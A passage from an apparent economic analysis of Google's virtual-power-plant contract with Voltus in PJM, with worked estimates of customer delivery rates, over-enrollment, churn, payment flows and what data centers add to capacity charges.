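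Langbein estimated that a customer with one hour's notice gains at least $1,425 per megawatt-hour by responding to an ordinary call. In a severe emergency, the gain rises to $3,725 because the customer also avoids a penalty of about $2,300.

Suppose a factory loses $2,000 in production for each megawatt-hour it gives up, and the aggregator passes all payments and penalties on to it. In an ordinary call, the factory is $575 worse off if it responds. From June 2028, when PJM starts charging half the emergency penalty, ignoring the call would cost the factory $1,150 on Langbein's figures, so it would be $575 better off responding.

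Results from years when penalties applied partly support this. In June 2022, PJM called customers in the Marion subzone, a small part of the utility AEP's territory, on three consecutive days. They delivered 83 percent of their commitments overall, compared with 67 percent in summer 2025. But penalties do not help when customers have nothing left to turn off, which seems to have been a large part of the problem in January 2026.

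### Thermostats and home batteries

The 112 percent score for utilities is encouraging for the household part of Google's virtual power plant. Many utility programs switch off air conditioners remotely, so residents don't have to read a message or interrupt work. However, Langbein did not separate homes from businesses, so automation is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

Adjusting thermostats saves less power as a call goes on. Most of the saving comes while the house warms up to the new setting. After that, the air conditioner has to run again to hold that temperature. When the call ends, it uses extra power to cool the house back down.

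Voltus could have households cut their use in turn during a long call. The next table shows how many it would need to keep the total cut at 100 megawatts for eight hours, if each house saves 1 kilowatt for two hours and then uses an extra 0.3 kilowatts for the next two. The figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the call | Houses called | Gross cut | Extra use by the previous group | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
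| Hours 1–2 | 100,000 | 100 MW | – | 100 MW |
| Hours 3–4 | 130,000 | 130 MW | 30 MW | 100 MW |
| Hours 5–6 | 139,000 | 139 MW | 39 MW | 100 MW |
| Hours 7–8 | 141,700 | 141.7 MW | 41.7 MW | 100 MW |

That comes to about 511,000 houses. If one household in five overrides the thermostat, Voltus needs about 638,000. The real number might be lower, because a higher thermostat setting keeps saving a little power after the first two hours. But a program that can deliver 100 megawatts from 100,000 houses in a two-hour test cannot sustain that for a whole afternoon and evening.

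An aggregator can check how much energy batteries hold before calling on them. The batteries' main limit is how long they can supply power. A battery that stores 12 kilowatt-hours can supply 2 kilowatts for six hours or 1.5 kilowatts for eight. If the owner keeps a fifth of the charge in case of a blackout, it can supply only 1.2 kilowatts for eight hours. Owners have the most reason to keep a reserve on days when PJM is short of power.

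Winter is harder for both thermostats and batteries. Where a thermostat controls electric heating, turning it down for long can leave a house dangerously cold. A battery has fewer good opportunities to recharge. Romero Luna found that demand averaged 125,573 megawatts from January 24 to February 2, 2026, which was 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history. Hourly demand stayed below 140,000 megawatts, so the average was at least about 90 percent of the peak. A battery can recharge on a summer night, when the grid usually has plenty of spare power, but recharging during a cold spell like that one adds to demand that is already high.

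PJM may also call customers twice in one winter day, for the morning and evening peaks. The 12-kilowatt-hour battery could supply 1.5 kilowatts through two four-hour calls without recharging. A single charge spread over the 23 hours of calls during Elliott would provide only about half a kilowatt. Good results from home batteries on a summer evening would therefore be weak evidence of how they would perform in a long winter shortage.

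### Enrolling more customers than the contract needs

Voltus can cover some failures by enrolling extra customers. If customers deliver 80 percent of what they promise:

Enrollment needed = 1,000 MW ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 MW

Lower delivery rates would require many more customers. The table applies rates from the calls above to the original gigawatt and to Google's full purchase.

| Delivery rate | Enrolled for 1,000 MW | Enrolled for 1,170 MW |
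|---|---|---|
| 80% (example) | 1,250 MW | 1,463 MW |
| 70% (monitor, June and July 2025) | 1,429 MW | 1,671 MW |
| 61% (aggregators, summer 2025) | 1,639 MW | 1,918 MW |
| 50% (monitor, January 2026) | 2,000 MW | 2,340 MW |

The 61 percent rate measures delivered reductions against what aggregators had sold. If some aggregators had enrolled more customers than they needed to cover their sales, the average customer delivered less than 61 percent of its promised cut.

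Aggregators have over-enrolled before, registering 10,632 megawatts in 2022/23 for commitments of 7,699. That 38 percent surplus probably contributed to their high scores during Elliott. Two years later, they had registered 7,215 megawatts, slightly less than the 7,350 they had committed.

If Voltus paid each extra customer $75,564 per megawatt, the customer's share in the earlier example for 2028/29, the additional 250 megawatts would cost about $19 million a year. That is more than half of Voltus's 30 percent share of the revenue from 1,000 megawatts, which would be about $32 million. Voltus could instead pay customers only for what they deliver, but fewer would then want to join.

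Over-enrollment works best when customers fail to cut their use for unrelated reasons, such as a broken switch or a manager on vacation. If 1,250 customers each promise to cut 1 megawatt and each has an independent 80 percent chance of responding, they deliver 1,000 megawatts on average but fall short about half the time. Enrolling 36 more customers raises the chance of reaching 1,000 megawatts to about 98 percent.

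But if a cold spell affects every customer at once and lowers the response rate to 50 percent, the same 1,286 sites deliver only about 643 megawatts. Voltus can reduce this risk by combining customers who have trouble cutting their use in different conditions, such as cold-storage warehouses and heated offices. However, Google's ban on fossil-fueled generators excludes some of the customers who could keep their grid use down through several days of cold.

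### More frequent calls

PJM expects to call on demand response more often as its reserves shrink, and the burden already varies widely by location. In summer 2025, PJM called Baltimore customers with one hour's notice on six days, for a total of about 39 hours. Those around Chicago got two calls totaling about ten hours. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026) reported that PJM called the Baltimore, Dominion and Pepco zones again in January and May 2026. PJM called them twice more in July, along with the rest of the region.

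PJM can limit a call to a small area. In February 2025, it called only customers around Ashburn, Virginia, a data center hub, and their use fell by an average of 46 megawatts, according to PJM.

Energy payments strongly affect how many calls a factory will accept. The factory that loses $2,000 of production per megawatt-hour receives $1,425 in energy payments, so each hour of a 1-megawatt cut costs it $575. Its capacity income of $75,564 covers about 131 of those hours a year. Without the energy payments, that income would cover only 38 hours, slightly less than PJM asked of some Baltimore customers in summer 2025.

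Some evidence suggests that customers tire of repeated calls. In the Marion subzone in 2022, they delivered 97 percent of their commitments on the first day, 86 percent on the second and 66 percent on the third. The Baltimore call of August 2025 was the sixth of that summer and had the lowest score, but it was also the longest. The region-wide calls in June and July 2025 had nearly identical results by the monitor's measure, so fatigue did not noticeably reduce performance over those five weeks.

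Customers who tire of calls can also leave. Advanced Energy United, an industry group, reported in its newsletter that state legislators and others feared existing customers would quit from event "fatigue" if PJM called on them before new data centers. If 3 percent of households left after each call, 83 percent would remain after six calls and 54 percent after twenty. Voltus could keep more households by calling different groups on different days, but it would then have to enroll more.

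### Keeping the capacity through 2040

Voltus can keep its promise to Google even if many of its original customers leave, as long as it replaces them. Suppose it has 1,000 megawatts in 2028 and loses the same percentage every year.

| Yearly loss | Left in 2040 without replacements | Replacements needed over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 540 MW | 600 MW |
| 10% | 282 MW | 1,200 MW |

At 10 percent, Voltus would have to recruit more capacity after 2028 than it had at the start. That recruiting would be less demanding than the planned growth of 270 to 360 megawatts a year, but it would last as long as the contract.

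A house with a battery is relatively easy to re-enroll after a family moves, because the battery usually stays. Voltus needs the new owners' consent, which they have a reason to give if the payments continue. When a factory closes, Voltus loses the site's entire reduction at once. PJM's method can still credit a closed site with a reduction, so Voltus would need to monitor actual electricity use.

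A recession could close many factories at once, but electricity demand would also fall, making the shortage less severe. Customers leaving because of frequent calls would be worse for the grid, since those calls come when PJM most needs the capacity. Replacements would then probably want more money. Paying 20 percent more for 1,000 megawatts would cost Voltus about $15 million a year, nearly half of its $32 million share in the earlier example, unless the contract lets it raise Google's price.

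## Who pays for the deal and who gains

Google pays Voltus, and Voltus pays the customers who cut their electricity use. These payments are small compared with the capacity charges everyone in PJM pays, so the deal's effect on those charges could matter more than the payments.

### The flow of payments

Because Google and Voltus have not disclosed a price, any total is only an illustration. Suppose Google pays the auction price for the 2027/28 delivery year, about $122,000 per megawatt:

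1,000 accredited MW × $122,039 = $122 million a year

If Voltus keeps 30 percent, as in the earlier examples, it gets about $37 million and its customers get about $85 million. Voltus has to cover recruitment, software, penalties and any extra customers out of its share. The total would be less than $11 million at the 2024/25 auction price, and $202 million at the price PJM simulated for the latest auction without a cap.

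Google's $122 million payment would equal 23 percent of what all demand response in PJM earned in 2025. It would be only about 0.15 percent of PJM's total billing, which rose 56 percent to $80.49 billion that year, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

Google's main gain would be connecting data centers sooner. The earlier estimate of the cost of idle chips assumed that a data center's equipment costs $8 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, 12 years of payments to Voltus would equal the cost of 67 days of equipment time, so Google would save more than it paid if the contract got a finished data center connected three months earlier. The savings would be smaller if Google could foresee the delay and order its chips later.

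### Whether Google still pays capacity charges

Google still pays ordinary capacity charges unless its utility or retailer agrees to credit it for the Voltus capacity. Those charges typically depend on a data center's own electricity use at peak hours. The Voltus contract lowers other customers' use, so it does not automatically reduce Google's charges.

Latitude Media reported that Voltus delivers the capacity to the load-serving entity, which would make a credit possible. Neither Google nor Voltus has said whether Google gets one. The table shows how much depends on this, assuming that a Google data center accounts for 100 megawatts of a utility's capacity requirement, that Voltus supplies 100 accredited megawatts, and that capacity costs the latest auction price.

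| Arrangement | Google pays Voltus | Google pays its utility for capacity | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility gives no credit | $11.9 million | $11.9 million | The utility's other customers save up to $11.9 million |
| The utility gives full credit | $11.9 million | nothing | No direct change |
| Voltus sells in the auction and Google adds 20 percent | $2.4 million | $11.9 million | Customers across PJM share the auction cost |

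Without a credit, Google pays for the same capacity twice. That would benefit the utility's other customers, but Google would be unlikely to accept it through 2040 unless it got something else, such as an earlier connection. A full credit fits better with the way hyperscalers have used contracts to supply capacity to utilities. It would cover at most 1,170 megawatts, and Google would still pay capacity charges on the rest of its demand in PJM.

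### How much data centers add to capacity costs

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive soon after the July 2026 auction that data centers account for an estimated $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of its $16.4 billion in charges. For the last four auctions together, he put their share at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent.

To make these estimates, the market monitor compares the actual result with a calculation that leaves existing and forecast data centers out of peak demand:

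Cost attributed to data centers = actual auction cost − auction cost without data centers

| Delivery year | Total, $ billion | Attributed to data centers, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |

The price cap, which began with the 2026/27 auction, limits the actual cost but has less effect on the cost calculated without data centers, so the falling share does not mean that data centers have become less important. In PJM's simulation, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. The monitor's calculation without data centers comes to $10.1 billion. The difference is $19.6 billion, or about two-thirds of the uncapped total, though the comparison is rough because it combines two different models.

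The monitor's figure estimates how much cheaper capacity would have been without data centers, but it doesn't show that they were the only cause of the price increase. Suppose a region could cope with either a new one-gigawatt data center or the closure of a one-gigawatt power plant, but prices rise because both happen in the same year. Leaving the data center out of the calculation would remove the whole increase, but so would keeping the plant open. PJM's new accreditation method also contributed to the first big price increase. The estimate is also uncertain because sellers might have made different offers, or closed more plants, if they had expected less demand.

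Some of the data centers do not exist yet, and if they never open, customers will have paid more because of a bad forecast. Utilities cut their forecasts sharply this fall, which makes this a serious possibility, but the cuts came too late to change the July auction. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor said that requiring new data centers to bring their own generation would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers. Data centers already in operation would still affect those customers.

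Despite these uncertainties, the basic finding is convincing. A report by New Jersey's utility regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that data centers are the main reason PJM now risks having too little capacity.

Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, Google and other companies cannot keep their promise to the White House to protect consumers from higher prices. Legalectric, an energy campaigner's blog, quotes the monitor as calling the present arrangement a "massive wealth transfer".

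If Google's utility gives it full credit, the Voltus contract would do part of what Bowring wants, because Google would pay for some of its own capacity outside the shared auction. But the contract would not meet his demand for new generation.

### Payments compared with higher bills

Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues, who attribute the increase partly to PJM's capacity prices. A household that paid $1,500 in 2024 would have paid about $255 to $300 more in 2025. That household might earn $38 a year from having an air-conditioning thermostat in Google's virtual power plant.

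The next table compares payments with capacity charges alone, using the 2028/29 auction price. It assumes that customers pay the full auction price, that Voltus keeps 30 percent, and that data centers account for 38 percent of the charge.

| | House with a thermostat | House with a battery | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 3 kW | 3 kW | 3 MW |
| Reduction sold | 1 kW, summer only | 2 kW, all year | 1 MW, all year |
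| Payment per year | $38 | $151 | $75,564 |
| Capacity charge per year | $356 | $356 | $355,875 |
| Increase since 2024/25 | $324 | $324 | $324,208 |
| Data centers' part of the charge | $137 | $137 | $136,700 |
| Payment as a share of data centers' part | 28% | 111% | 55% |

The factory earns 2,000 times as much as the house with a thermostat, but its payment covers only about twice as large a share of what data centers add to its charges. That share depends on how much of its peak demand a customer can cut. On these assumptions, a customer has to sell a year-round cut of about 60 percent of its peak to recover the data centers' part of its capacity charge. Even a customer that could cut its use to zero would recover only about 70 percent of the increase in that charge since 2024/25.

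The house with a battery gains the most, but it also has to pay for the battery. A factory that fixed its electricity costs in a private contract before prices rose may end up better off, because it can earn the payment without paying the higher price.

The payments do little about the energy and transmission costs that Bowring says data centers have also raised. PJM's average wholesale energy price rose from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. If a supplier passed on the whole increase, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $170 more. Data centers are only one reason for the price increase, since fuel prices and the weather also affect energy costs.

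The companies emphasize that these payments are new income for customers. "We're creating new revenues, we're helping them save money," Guernsey told Canary Media, adding that the deal helps deliver energy storage. This point is fair for a household that would otherwise face the same higher bill and earn nothing.

The amount of new income for customers depends on who enrolls. If 60 percent of the capacity would not have been available without the contract, as in the earlier example, about $51 million of the $85 million would be new. Much of the rest would replace money customers could have earned through PJM's auction.

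Customers also bear costs when they cut their power use. A factory that loses $575 on each megawatt-hour it cuts, after energy payments, would lose about $17,000 by cutting one megawatt for 30 hours. It would keep about $58,000 of its $75,564 payment.

### What an extra gigawatt does to the auction price

The deal could help customers who never enroll if it lowers the auction price. Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts of capacity. Sellers offer 98 gigawatts at $100 per megawatt-day or less, another gigawatt at $150, one at $250 and one at $400. The region has to accept the $250 offer to reach 100 gigawatts, and at that price all 100 gigawatts cost about $9.1 billion a year.

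If a new virtual power plant offers a gigawatt at a low price, the region no longer needs the $250 offer. The price drops to $150, and customers save about $3.65 billion a year, which is 30 times the $122 million that Google might pay. The table shows what happens when a one-gigawatt data center also connects.

| Situation | Capacity needed | Price without a cap | Price with a $325 cap | Shortage with the cap |
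|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 GW | $250 | $250 | none |
| Virtual power plant only | 100 GW | $150 | $150 | none |
| Data center only | 101 GW | $400 | $325 | 1 GW |
| Both | 101 GW | $250 | $250 | none |
| Both, but only 0.6 GW of the capacity is new | 101 GW | $400 | $325 | 0.4 GW |

If the data center would have connected anyway, the virtual power plant spares other customers a large price increase. But if Google's contract is what allows the data center to connect, the price stays at $250 and other customers gain nothing. They are worse off if only 0.6 gigawatts of the capacity is new, because the data center's demand then exceeds the supply the contract adds.

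A real auction has many more offers and a sloping demand curve, so one gigawatt would probably change the price less abruptly. But even a small change would matter, because PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in the latest auction. Each $1 reduction in the price per megawatt-day is worth about $50 million a year, so a reduction of $2.42 would match Google's $122 million. Customers who had fixed their costs would not benefit right away.

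For now, the price is unlikely to fall. With 1,000 more megawatts, PJM would still have been 5,831 short in July, and the price would have stayed at the cap. Even eliminating the shortage might not lower the price. PJM exceeded its reserve target in the auction for 2026/27, and the price still reached the cap. Without the cap, it would have been $388.57, according to PJM's simulation.

When PJM is short of capacity, buying more in the auction can raise customers' costs. PJM estimates that the July auction cost $0.8 billion less than it would have if enough capacity had been available at the capped price. If Voltus had sold another 1,000 megawatts in that auction, customers would have paid about $119 million more and gotten a more reliable grid. If Google pays for that capacity instead, other customers get the added reliability without this cost, unless the contract also brings an equal amount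 of new demand.

The price cap has saved customers far more than the deal could save them while the cap lasts. The market monitor estimated that the cap reduced costs by $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported, and PJM put the saving in the third at $13.3 billion. The current limits cover only one more auction, for 2029/30. Google's virtual power plant should reach full size around 2030, so it could affect the price in later auctions. It could affect the price earlier if PJM removes enough data centers from its forecast to bring the price below the cap.

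Existing power plants have gained most from the high prices. New plants and upgrades account for only about $62 million of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction. Demand response will earn about $832 million, so Voltus and its customers also benefit from the shortage that data centers have helped create. If the price fell, capacity sellers would lose roughly what customers saved, and Voltus would earn less on any capacity it still sells in the auction.

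### Who can take part

The virtual power plant is open to homes and businesses, but some can sell much more than others. A homeowner can install a battery, while a renter usually needs the landlord's permission and may move before the battery has paid for itself. Renters who control their own thermostats could still join, but if their rent includes electricity, a bill credit would go to the landlord.

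A household without a battery or central air conditioning may have little to offer. If a controllable window unit cut its power use by half a kilowatt, the household would earn about $19 a year. A small shop that could cut 5 kilowatts all year would earn about $378, but the owner might not want to dim the lights or let the shop get warm while customers are there.

Small sites are also less attractive to Voltus. At the latest auction price, its 30 percent share would be about $16 a year from an air-conditioning thermostat and $32,000 from a factory that cuts its demand by 1 megawatt. If enrolling a household cost $100, Voltus would need more than six years to recover the money. The agreements with Octopus and Sunrun should lower the cost of enrollment.

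The partnerships with Octopus and Sunrun will not reach every household. Octopus sells electricity to consumers, so joining through it is easiest in states such as New Jersey, where customers can choose their supplier. Sunrun will supply capacity only from homes that already have solar panels and batteries. Voltus or another partner would have to recruit the households that neither company reaches.

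How widely the money spreads depends largely on the undisclosed split between homes and businesses. Given Voltus's experience, businesses will probably provide most of the capacity at first. At the 2027/28 price, 100 accredited megawatts would bring customers about $8.5 million a year. That could be about $78,600 for each of 109 factories, or $79 for each of about 109,000 homes offering a 1-kilowatt reduction year-round.
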